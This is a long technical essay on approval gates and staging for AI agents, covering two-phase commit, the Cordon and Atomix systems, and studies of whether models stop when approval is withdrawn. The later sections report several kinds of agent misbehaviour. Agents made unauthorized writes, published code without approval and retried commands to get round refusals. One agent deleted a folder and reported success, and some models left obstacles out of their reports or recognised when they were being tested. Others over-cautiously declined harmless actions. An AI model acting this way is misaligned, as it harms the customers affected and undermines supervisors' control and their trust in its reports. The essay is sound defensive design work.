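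Extra coordinators make blocking less likely. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit protocol uses 2F + 1 coordinators and can make progress as long as F + 1 of them are working, so with five coordinators, two can fail. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case where F = 0. Extra coordinators can preserve a supervisor's decision when some of them fail, but they can't make that decision for the supervisor.

### The account closure in two phases

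In an approval, the gate acts as the coordinator and the supervisor makes the decision. The participants are the payment service, the mail server and the customer database. We assume for now that all three can prepare an action without carrying it out.

| Time | What happens | State of the refund, email and deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The gate asks all three participants to prepare | Not ready |
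| 10:00:01 | All three vote "yes", and the gate shows the supervisor one request for the whole closure | Prepared |
| 10:20:00 | The supervisor approves, and the gate writes "commit" to disk | Prepared |
| 10:20:01 | The gate sends out the decision | Carried out |

Three "yes" votes are enough to commit in the ordinary protocol, but here they are required before the gate asks the supervisor for approval. If she rejects the closure at 10:20, the gate records "abort" and the participants discard what they prepared. The customer keeps her account and receives no email, and the company has nothing to compensate for.

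The vote also catches problems that would otherwise appear halfway through the closure. If the customer has an open dispute, the database votes "no" at 10:00:01, and the gate aborts the closure before any money moves and without asking the supervisor.

Suppose instead that the supervisor approves, the gate writes "commit" to disk and tells the payment service, and then crashes. The customer has her refund, but the mail server and the database are still waiting. When the gate restarts at 10:35, it reads the decision from disk and sends it to all three participants. The payment service has already recorded the transaction's identifier, so it doesn't pay twice, and the other two finish their work. Two-phase commit therefore guarantees that all three effects eventually happen, but not that they happen at the same moment.

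If the gate had crashed just before writing to disk, there would be no record of the decision, even though the supervisor had clicked "approve", and the gate would have to abort or ask her again. It should therefore display "approved" only after the write has succeeded. After that, it must not report the closure as stopped, because the participants will carry it out however long the repair takes.

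### No prepare step, and locks that last all night

Few companies could run the closure this way, because most outside services have no prepare step. A mail server, for example, will send a message once it accepts it. Mohammadi and colleagues, who built Atomix, point out that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems all lack this step, and that software placed in front of them can't make up for its absence.

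Even where a prepare step exists, its designers expected the decision to follow within moments. Once a database has guaranteed that it can complete a change, it keeps the affected records locked to prevent conflicting changes. This can be useful during a twenty-minute wait, because a colleague who tries to record a manual refund for the same customer at 10:10 has to wait, so that refund can't make the supervisor's approval out of date. But if the request arrives in the evening and the supervisor answers in the morning, nobody can update the customer's record all night.

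The PostgreSQL manual advises against leaving a transaction in the prepared state for long. A prepared transaction keeps holding its locks, interferes with the routine that reclaims storage, and in extreme cases can force the whole database to shut down. The manual recommends switching the feature off unless a separate program tracks prepared transactions and closes them promptly. Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a newer copy of the manual page, includes the same warning.

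A company whose systems do support the prepare step can put the supervisor's decision before it. The gate stores the proposed closure without locking anything while she decides, and runs all four steps once she has approved. The locks then last for a fraction of a second. But a participant can now vote "no" after she has approved, in which case her approval has no effect and the gate has to report the reason.

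### Drafts, holds and version numbers

Several everyday arrangements do part of the same job without a formal protocol.

| Arrangement | What is ready in advance | What releases it | If no answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | The finished message | Sending it | The draft stays where it is |
| Pull request | The code change, on a separate branch | Merging it | The request stays open while the main code moves on |
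| Card authorisation | A hold on the payer's money | Capturing the payment | The hold lapses |
| Timed reservation | A seat or a room | Confirming it | The reservation lapses |
| Version check | The request and a record's version number | A write that succeeds only if the check passes | Nothing needs cleaning up |

A draft is the simplest form of staging, and it suits the closure email. The agent writes the whole message, the supervisor reads exactly what the customer will receive, and the mail server gets it only after she approves.

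A pull request stages a code change. A reviewer studies the change and the test results, and the merge is the effect that needs approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) uses pull requests as its main example. Before agents, the person who approved a merge usually also held the login that carried it out, so approving and merging went together. An agent may now hold that login while the reviewer works elsewhere, so staging needs credential confinement. Drafts need it too, since an agent that can write one can often send it.

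Reviewers often want to correct a staged effect instead of accepting or rejecting it. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this by recording separate digests of the original, the correction and the result. The software releases only the corrected version, and any later change to it cancels the approval.

Card payments have a prepare step too. A hotel that takes a card at check-in usually asks the bank to authorise an amount, which sets the money aside without moving it. The hotel collects the money with a second request, called a capture, and an authorisation that nobody captures lapses. An agent buying a $500 ticket could authorise the payment and leave the capture until a person has approved. This doesn't work for the $400 refund, because an authorisation holds a payer's money for a charge. The cardholder also can't spend the $500 while it is held, so a company that wants nothing to happen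 before a person answers needs approval for the authorisation as well.

Bookings for seats and rooms work in a similar way, through a pattern called try-confirm-cancel, in which a service first reserves something and then confirms or cancels it. Because each reservation expires, the service never waits indefinitely for a failed coordinator. But reservations for the same trip can expire at different times. If the airline's hold ends at 10:15 and the hotel's at noon, a supervisor who approves the trip at 10:20 may end up with a room and no flight. The software can reduce this risk by showing her the earliest expiry time and refusing to confirm anything once one of the holds has expired.

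The last arrangement in the table reserves nothing. It is called optimistic because it assumes conflicts will be rare. Everyone keeps working, and the software checks the record's version only when it writes.

A version check is safe, but it often blocks actions that were still fine. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested it on 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, while another program changed the data at the worst moment. Some changes made the action wrong, while others, such as an update to an audit field, were harmless. With no check, or with a separate check just before the write, 45.5% of all writes were unsafe. A version check prevented all unsafe writes, but it also blocked the action after 80% of the harmless changes. Checking the conditions the action depends on, such as whether its approval still held, also prevented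 all unsafe writes and blocked none of the harmless cases.

The more precise check is worth having in an approval system because each needless block may mean another question for the supervisor. But it covers only the conditions someone has listed. When the researchers added five hazards that weren't on the list, it missed all five.

The software also has to record the version number itself when it reads the record, rather than rely on the model to repeat it. When the software compared the record with the version the model had written into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its requests, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been shown. Sometimes that number matched the record after the change, and the write went through. When the software used the version it had recorded at the time of reading, no unsafe writes occurred.

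### Nothing leaves until the state behind it is settled

Crash recovery research has a related rule about when a program may act on the outside world. Programs that must survive crashes save their state from time to time. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides recovery methods into those that rely only on saved states and those that also keep a log. With either kind, a program that crashes returns to an earlier state and continues from there, but the outside world can't be returned to an earlier state.

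Suppose a program saves its state at 10:00, prints a cheque at 10:05 and crashes at 10:06. It restarts from the 10:00 state, receives its messages in a different order and this time doesn't print a cheque. Somebody now holds a cheque that the program has no record of. This is called the output commit problem. The solution is to save the state that produced an output, or enough of a log to rebuild that state, before releasing the output to the outside world. The extra write delays every output.

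The problem is worse for an agent, because a language model may produce different output when it runs again. An agent that restarts from a saved state could propose a refund of $350 after already proposing and paying one of $400. Its software would treat the second refund as new and give it a new label, so the payment service would pay both. To prevent this, the software has to save the model's output to disk before acting on it.

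Mohammadi and colleagues tested agents without such a rule by having them start work that would later fail or be cancelled, then counting the emails they sent anyway. An agent that recovered by returning to a saved state sent 200 of 500 emails that it should have withheld, all 200 after a tool failure or a timeout.

An approval is part of the state that an effect depends on, so it must also be saved to disk before the effect happens. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the approval to their ledger before the software contacts the outside service. If the service then fails, the software tries again, using an idempotency key computed from the approval record. If the service has acted but the ledger has no approval, the software blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review.

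In recovery research, software can release an effect once its state is saved, which takes milliseconds. With an approval gate, a person must also agree, which can take hours. The software needs somewhere to keep the effect until both have happened.

### Halting a run or holding an action

It matters whether a gate can hold an effect for later or can only stop the agent. The theory of run-time monitors, programs that watch another program and step in when it is about to break a rule, shows how much. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, starts from the simplest monitor, which can only terminate the program. Schneider had shown in 2000 that such a monitor can enforce only safety rules, which a run breaks at a definite point and cannot then repair.

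Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress an action and insert one. A monitor with both powers can hold an action back and release it later.

Suppose the agent proposes the closure email before the supervisor answers. Let e be the email, y her "yes" and n her "no". The company accepts the run e y but wants no email if she answers n.

| Monitor | On seeing e | If y follows | If n follows |
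|---|---|---|---|
| Can only halt, and lets e through | Sends the email | Correct | The email has gone out wrongly |
| Can only halt, and stops at e | Ends the run | It has destroyed an acceptable run | Correct |
| Can hold and release | Keeps the email | Sends it, which is correct | Discards it, which is correct |

When the agent attempts e, the halting monitor must allow it or stop the agent before it's clear whether approval will follow, and either choice is wrong in one of the two cases. A monitor that can hold the email can delay this decision.

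A gate that could only halt runs could satisfy the approval contract by ending every run in which the agent proposed the email too early, but the company would lose a lot of work. If the gate can hold actions instead, the agent can propose them in any order, and the gate decides the order in which they take effect.

The theory treats a run as a sequence of actions and leaves out the results the program waits for after each one. A real agent that requests a refund waits for a reply, so a gate that holds the refund has to return something in the meantime.

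### Cordon holds back a whole task

Cordon, a June 2026 system by Chen and colleagues, stages everything an agent does in one task and treats local and outside changes differently.

Cordon puts file changes into a shadow state, a private version of the workspace. If the agent deletes a file and then lists the folder, the file no longer appears, but it is still in the real folder. Emails, messages and other outside actions go into an outbox, which stores each one with its destination, its content, an idempotency key and whether anyone has approved it. Cordon also records which earlier results each step used. When the task is finished, Cordon checks all of this together, then either moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the outbox, or discards both.

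The joint check matters because harmless steps can add up to a harmful task. In the researchers' example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are routine, so a person approving the calls one at a time might see nothing wrong. Only the connection between the calls shows that the message may contain the key. In another case, a clean-up command stays inside a folder where the agent may delete files, but the staged result shows that it would delete far more than the policy allows.

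Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to an effect the policy forbade.

| Protection | Stopped before the effect | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Existing kinds of defence | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row combines nine kinds of defence, such as rules for single tool calls and filters on outgoing text. Each faced only five of the workflows, and the researchers tested their own stand-ins instead of commercial products. A company that used several defences together might do better than 14 out of 45. The workflows were also based on the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score shows that the design works as intended but is weaker evidence of how it would handle risks that nobody had in mind.

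Cordon added a moderate delay when requests were approved. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when a preset policy approved every request. When the policy rejected risky requests, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the run ended earlier. The agent used about a quarter fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with Cordon in every case. Cordon copies the workspace before each command, so commands take longer to start in large projects. On two public benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did as well with Cordon as without it.

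Cordon undid a failed step by discarding its staged work, which took about 4 milliseconds and left nothing behind. The agent could then resume its task in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never resume. A stricter Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

Cordon can't give outside effects the all-or-nothing guarantee of two-phase commit. It moves the file changes into place together, but it releases the outbox entries one by one and can't recall the first if the second fails. After a crash, it doesn't resend an entry it had already dispatched unless there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed. In the account closure, the supervisor could get a note saying that the email may or may not have gone out, and she would have to check by hand. Cordon also gives no protection for tools that change things in ways it can't observe.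 It either blocks these tools or records that they crossed the boundary.

### Atomix settles who goes first

Staged tasks can also conflict. While one agent's closure waits for approval, a second agent may change the delivery address on the same customer's last order. Atomix (Mohammadi et al., February 2026) adds an ordering rule for such cases.

Atomix groups an agent's actions into transactions and numbers them in order. Each transaction lists the resources that it reads or changes, such as "customer 1187". When the list is complete, the agent's software seals the transaction, and nothing can join it after that. For every resource r, Atomix keeps a marker called a frontier. The software moves the frontier to number e only when every transaction with a number below e that touches r has finished. A sealed transaction T with number e(T) and resource list R(T) may commit only if

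frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

T can commit only after all earlier work on everything it touches has finished. Suppose the closure is number 12 and the address change is number 15. The address change can't commit until the closure has committed or aborted. If the closure commits, the second agent's information is out of date, so Atomix aborts the address change and lets the agent try again. Work on other customers continues.

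In a test with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix made no conflicting changes in 100 runs, while the version without transactions made about five per run. Locking the whole workflow was just as safe, but it made each task wait 112 milliseconds on average, and about 45 milliseconds even when the agents were working on different orders. With 64 agents and a single lock, the wait rose to 2.4 seconds, even though each agent paused for only a fraction of a second to plan. If each agent had held that lock while waiting for a supervisor, all the others would have had to wait too.

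Atomix has a similar problem on a smaller scale. While the closure waits twenty minutes for an answer, no later transaction on that customer's account can commit. This is usually tolerable for one customer. But when many tasks share something, such as a budget, one unanswered request would hold them all up, so the company needs to reject requests that aren't answered within a time limit.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether Atomix could hold back an email from a task that was going to fail. Every method in the table delivered all 500 emails that it should have sent.

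| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| Return to a saved state | 200 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as reversible | 300 |

These totals combine five reasons for stopping. The closest to a supervisor's rejection is a veto just before the commit, and in that case compensation and saved states, like Atomix, sent no email by mistake. Atomix's advantage comes from the other four reasons, such as timeouts and failed tools. It also takes less code to set up than try-confirm-cancel, about 17 lines per tool instead of about 50.

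The last row shows how much depends on correct labels. A developer has to declare what each tool touches and whether its effect is reversible. In a separate test where the declarations were too narrow, 66 conflicting changes got through in 200 runs. When the software moved the frontier too early, all 200 runs committed in the wrong order. The prototype runs as a single process, so nobody has tested it across several machines.

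Atomix holds effects labeled irreversible until the commit, but it carries out most of those labeled reversible immediately and compensates if the transaction aborts. In the holiday example, it books the hotel before a person has approved the trip, which the first clause of the approval contract forbids. If the person then rejects the trip, the company owes the cancellation fee. A company that uses Atomix as an approval gate therefore has to label every effect that needs approval as irreversible, even if the effect is easy to undo.

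### What the agent can see in the meantime

Atomix carries out reversible actions early so that the agent gets the hotel's real confirmation and can plan around it. When Atomix holds an email, the agent receives only a notice that the email is queued and learns the outcome when the whole transaction commits or aborts.

Staging an email hardly affects the agent's later work, since the mail server's reply contains little that the agent needs. Staging a refund can hold up later steps. Suppose the payment service issues a reference number when it pays, and the confirmation email is supposed to quote it. The number doesn't exist while the refund is staged, so the agent can't finish the email and the supervisor can't read the final version.

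The company could have the software insert the number when it releases the email. The supervisor would then approve a text with a blank and would have to specify what may go there. Or the company could pay the refund first and let the agent write the email afterwards, but the closure would no longer be all-or-nothing, and the email would need its own approval. The simplest solution may be to leave the number out.

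Files and databases are easier to stage because software can compute a change's result without making it permanent. Cordon's shadow state lets the agent read its own staged changes. Two-phase commit doesn't do this by itself. In PostgreSQL, a session that has prepared a change can't see it until someone commits it, so an agent checking its work would find the old data and might make the change again.

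Shorter transactions let an agent commit results sooner. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, divide a data-analysis task into small cycles in which the agent explores, executes and validates. Each cycle commits its changes once they pass validation, and later cycles build only on committed work. Their agent scored 10.6% higher than the best existing ones on public benchmarks. That result covers analysis in a workspace where software validates the changes and a failed cycle only has to be retried. If a person had to approve each cycle, shorter cycles would mean more approval requests, and each approval would make part of the job permanent before that person had seen the rest.

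A staged effect can also fail when the software releases it. The supervisor approves the refund, but the payment service finds that the customer's card has expired, and no money moves. By then the agent may have finished its run, knowing only that the refund was queued. Someone has to make sure the failure is reported to the agent or to a person who can deal with it. The notice that the refund is queued should make clear that nothing has happened yet, because a model that reads "refund accepted" is likely to tell the customer that her money is on its way.

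## Do agents stop by themselves when approval is missing or withdrawn?

A company could skip the work of building gates, reservations and staging if its agent reliably obeyed an instruction to issue refunds only with a supervisor's current approval. Summer Yue's agent had a similar instruction and deleted her emails anyway, but a single incident doesn't show how often or why agents fail this way. Santos-Grueiro tested five models for this. The stronger ones nearly always obeyed once they learned that an approval no longer held, but most of them did not reliably check whether an approval still held.

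### Eighteen tasks with a change in the middle

Each of 18 tasks required an agent to read records, prepare a change and write it to a service. The agent's instructions allowed the write only while the approval and its conditions still held. When the agent's first call to prepare or write a change returned, the test software withdrew the approval, cancelled the run or changed a fact the approval depended on.

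In the silent condition, the agent was not told about the change. In the notice condition, the result of the preparation step included a plain statement of what had changed. In the third condition, the agent received no notice but could query a status tool at any time. In the refund example, the supervisor withdraws her approval in another system, and the agent either hears nothing, reads about it when the prepared refund comes back, or can find out by querying the status tool.

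Each model faced 36 changes per condition, two for each task, with no gate to stop a bad write. The table shows how often each model finished the task by making a change it was no longer authorized to make.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
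| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because they cover only the runs that Anthropic's service answered. Across the whole study, the service refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs under its cybersecurity category, which also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's totals cover a different mix of tasks from the other models' totals.

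Every model usually went ahead without a signal, but GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models almost never did after a notice. The notice helped Qwen less, partly because Qwen often requested the preparation and the write in the same turn. In 12 of its 15 bad completions, Qwen had already requested the write when the notice arrived.

To separate late notices from ignored ones, Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change and in which the notice came before any write. Qwen's unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3 of 22, and Gemma's from 32 to 8 of 32. Gemma therefore still went ahead in a quarter of the cases where it received a clear notice in time, while the other three models never went ahead after such a notice.

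The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal and Sonnet somewhat, but made little difference to the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 of 36, Fable in 13 of 27, Gemma in 6 and Qwen in none. A company that wants its agent to act on a withdrawal should therefore have its software report it in the next tool result, rather than wait for the agent to ask.

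The tasks were synthetic, each ran once per condition, and the changes always came at an awkward moment. The counts measure what models do when authority disappears, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

### What the agents could have found out

Even in the silent condition, the agent could have seen some of these changes by reading again with its ordinary tools. It could have found that a record had moved to a new version, a required step was no longer complete or an element on a page had changed. Those tools could not reveal a withdrawn approval or a cancelled run, so separating the two kinds of silent run gives a fairer picture of the models.

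| Model | Bad completions when a second read would have shown the change | Bad completions when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 14 | 15 of 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 14 | 17 of 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 14 | 21 of 22 |

The left column measures how careful the models are, and even the best ones failed in more than half of the cases. The right column is weak evidence about the models, because an agent that can't learn of a withdrawal can avoid acting on a withdrawn approval only by not acting at all. Better training might improve the results in the left column, but improving those in the right column requires a notice of withdrawal, a status tool or a check at the service.

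An agent can also fail to use a fact it has already read. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. The researchers rebuilt recorded runs up to the final review page, asked the agent whether to submit or stop, and then let it continue. Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points, while performance on harmless tasks fell by less than 3 points.

Nearly all the benefit came from cases where the decisive fact was on the review page itself, where harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the fact several steps earlier, in the request email, it usually answered "submit", and the question changed almost nothing. For example, a customer might ask by email for her account to be closed only after her dispute is settled. An agent that read this at the start may still have it in context ten steps later but fail to apply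 it. The company can make that less likely by repeating the condition on the last page before the closure.

An agent may give the right answer and still not act on it. At one setting, agents that had just answered "stop" went on to confirm in 14 of 66 cases.

### After a refusal

When a gate refuses an action, the agent still has to decide what to do next. Santos-Grueiro gave the five models two real bugs to fix in Requests, a widely used Python library, working through OpenHands. The agent had to edit the code, test it, commit it and publish it to the live version. If it lost approval for that, its instructions told it to publish to a separately approved trial environment instead. (Engineers call such an environment "staging", which has nothing to do with staging an effect.)

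Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so the useful results come from the other three models, with 12 runs in each condition.

| Condition | Live version | Trial environment only | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stays in force | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent withdrawal, with the gate | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Visible withdrawal, with the gate | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Silent withdrawal, without a check on the approval | 12, all unauthorized | 0 | 0 |

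The agents followed their instructions only when something refused their attempt to publish. In the second row, none of them checked the status of the approval before first trying to publish, although their instructions named a command for doing so. After the gate refused, they did what the instructions allowed. In the last row, where nothing refused the attempt, the same models published unauthorized code every time, and all of it passed the tests.

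The service study also had a version with a gate. In 42 of each model's runs with the gate, the model could still proceed in a permitted way, such as by rereading a record or completing a missing step. GPT-5.6 Sol found the permitted way in 30 of these runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 of the runs that its provider answered. Sonnet had obeyed every notice, but it found a permitted way less often than Gemma, which had ignored several. Stopping and finding a permitted alternative are evidently different skills, so a company that wants both has to test each one.

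When an agent is blocked, looking for another route is useful only if it picks a permitted one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of this, both starting just after the agent is blocked. In one, a second model called Auto-review has rejected a command, with an instruction not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

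The other test used barriers in the surrounding software, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around these in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran both tests without its usual safeguards. The gap between the two tests suggests that the wording of a refusal matters. "Access denied" could mean that a setting is broken or that someone has decided to refuse access, and an agent that assumes a broken setting will try to fix it. The gate's message should say that a person has refused the refund and what the agent may do instead.

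### Full marks for an unauthorized change

Santos-Grueiro ran the five models on three of the original shop tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Khan also used: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. Santos-Grueiro kept the benchmark's tools and official scorer, but added an approval for the customer's account, which its owner could withdraw, and a tool for checking the approval's status. The approval was stored outside the shop's database.

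| Condition | Runs | Official successes | Unauthorized changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval stays in force, no gate | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Approval stays in force, with a gate | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Withdrawn just before the first change, no gate | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Withdrawn just before the first change, with a gate | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawal visible to an agent that checks, no gate | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The last row leaves out Qwen, which never checked. In the third row, no model had a chance to learn that the approval had been withdrawn, so those 13 changes aren't evidence of careless behaviour. They do show a fault in the official scorer, which compares the final database with the expected one and gave all 13 full marks. In the last row, four models read that the approval was gone and correctly left the account alone, but the scorer gave every one of those runs zero.

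A benchmark that measures only success therefore doesn't distinguish authorized changes from unauthorized ones, and it counts a correct decision to stop as a failure. τ-bench was designed without this approval, so there was no reason for its scoring to account for it. But where approvals can lapse, a developer who used such a score to choose between two agents would pick the one that goes ahead anyway, and a developer who trained an agent on it would reward the same behavior.

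Santos-Grueiro proposes reporting whether an agent's actions were authorized alongside whether the agent succeeded. In another of the studies, Qwen reached the desired end state in 262 of 270 runs but was authorized to do what it did in only 55.

Safety scores based on outcomes have the opposite problem, because they can count a run as safe when the agent attempted something harmful and the environment happened to prevent it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) calls this "accidental safety". The same attempt might succeed in another environment. In one of the paper's cases, nothing prevented the harm. A task that started with archiving a single file ended with an instruction to permanently delete everything in a documents folder, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so without asking and reported success.

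Under the scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a grader goes through a run message by message and records whether the agent asked before going beyond its task, whether it told the user before or after acting, and how easily someone could reverse each action. An agent that discloses an extra step and explains how to revert it gets credit only if the step is reversible. This rule is sensible because instructions for reverting an action are useless when it can't be reversed, as with a sent email.

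### Refusing harmless actions too

A test of caution has to include acceptable actions, because a model that always refused would never act without approval. In Santos-Grueiro's controlled study, which used 54 synthetic tasks, the model received a proposed action and the software's verdict on whether the evidence for it was still valid. It had to answer "commit" or "abort", and could not recheck the evidence or ask anyone.

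| Model | Committed despite a warning | Committed when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

Fable's numbers again exclude runs that its provider refused. Qwen committed nearly every action. The models that followed the warnings also declined many harmless actions. GPT-5.6 Sol declined all 54 of them because it would not act without first rechecking the evidence, which the study didn't permit.

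That objection is reasonable, and GPT-5.6 Sol's other results support it. In the service study, where it could reread records, it completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed. Its caution was a problem only when it had no way to resolve its doubts. An agent that has to decide without rechecking will tend to be either reckless or too cautious to be useful, so a company that wants careful behaviour should give its agent a way to check.

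Agents can also misjudge when to ask. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested requests that could refer to more than one record. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, often cancelled one of the matching records without asking. In 63% of those runs, its final message mentioned the other match, but only after the cancellation had gone through. Other agents asked a question when there was no ambiguity to resolve.

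### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI has worked on safeguards for agents since Operator, the browser agent it previewed in January 2025. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* from that July describes extending Operator's controls to a broader product. Recent cards give more detailed results for much more capable models.

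To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI placed models in realistic office software with email, messaging, sales and project tools. The tasks had vague instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions that tell the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table shows the share of runs with a bad outcome.

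| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is close to a direct test of whether an instruction can replace a gate, since the policy is only text that the model reads. The policy removed about four-fifths of the older model's unauthorized transactions. The newer model needed it less, and neither model took a destructive action with the policy in place. But GPT-6 Astra still made an unauthorized transaction in about one in 23 runs. OpenAI designed the tasks to be hard, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. It would have to be extremely low before a company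 could rely on the policy instead of a gate for payments.

OpenAI also simulated using GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, shows no clear further gain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores from a model that more often recognises a test are a step backwards. That seems right as far as it goes, because a model that behaves better when it detects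 a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI discusses this problem and the difficulty of generalising from tests to real use in *How we measure alignment* (2026).

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a similar pattern. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If the model already recognizes such actions as transgressive, repeating the rule in its instructions may not help much. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the incidents its monitoring found made up fewer than 0.01% of completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. A million completions could still include dozens of such incidents.

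### Good behaviour behind a gate

These habits help even when a gate makes the final decision, because they reduce the number of bad requests that reach a supervisor. If a gate had caught every unauthorized transaction in OpenAI's test, 1,000 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy would have given the supervisor 380 bad requests to review, compared with 43 for GPT-6 Astra with the policy. The supervisor is more likely to read 43 requests properly than 380.

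She also depends on the agent to report honestly what happened. The GPT-6.2 models were more prone to leave obstacles out of their reports. If the gate refuses a refund and the agent doesn't report the refusal, the company could believe that it has paid the customer. The gate's own log is a safer record, and the company can compare it with the agent's report.

A gate is less disruptive when the agent can continue the job after a refusal. In some LangChain runs, a protected ticket service refused a write because the facts had changed. In all 20 of these runs that used models other than Qwen, the agent read the ticket again before doing anything else. These agents then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones.

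None of this helps if the approval changes after the agent last checks it. If the supervisor withdraws her approval just after the agent has confirmed it, an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will still send the $400, unless the payment service also checks the approval.

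## When should the person be asked, and how much does the answer add?

A company that wants a supervisor's approval for an account closure has to decide when to ask for it. It could ask her separately before the refund, the email and the deletion. It could ask once about the agent's plan, or once at the end, when all three effects are staged. Or it could let software approve ordinary closures and ask her only about unusual ones.

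| When the company asks | What the supervisor can know | What her "no" can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The exact action and everything so far, but not what comes next | That action and later ones |
| Once, for the plan | The intended steps, but not what the agent will find | Everything |
| At the end, for a staged bundle | Every effect in its final form | Everything the software has held back |
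| Only on exceptions | The unusual action and why the software flagged it | That action, but nothing the software has let through |

If the company asks before each action, the supervisor sees the exact refund but has to approve it before anyone knows whether the deletion will succeed. Another drawback, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, is that nobody can start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command and file change.

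A person can approve a whole plan with one answer, and people seem to read plans more critically than requests for single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the coding agent presents but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. Closer reading probably explains only part of the gap, since most single actions are harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach. Plans are also vague. A plan to "refund what we owe" doesn't specify an amount or card because the agent hasn't looked them up yet, so the software still has to check each exact action later.

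### Checking along the way

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated the timing of checks as a way to save the user time. They noticed that people who find a mistake usually look for the first wrong step, explain the correction, and wait while the agent redoes everything from there. If the user has verified the work up to one step and next checks it at a later one, the expected time for that stretch is roughly

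time to check + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to redo the work)

A longer stretch between checks means fewer checks, but an error during that stretch is more likely and takes longer to repair. The software works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total checking and repair time.

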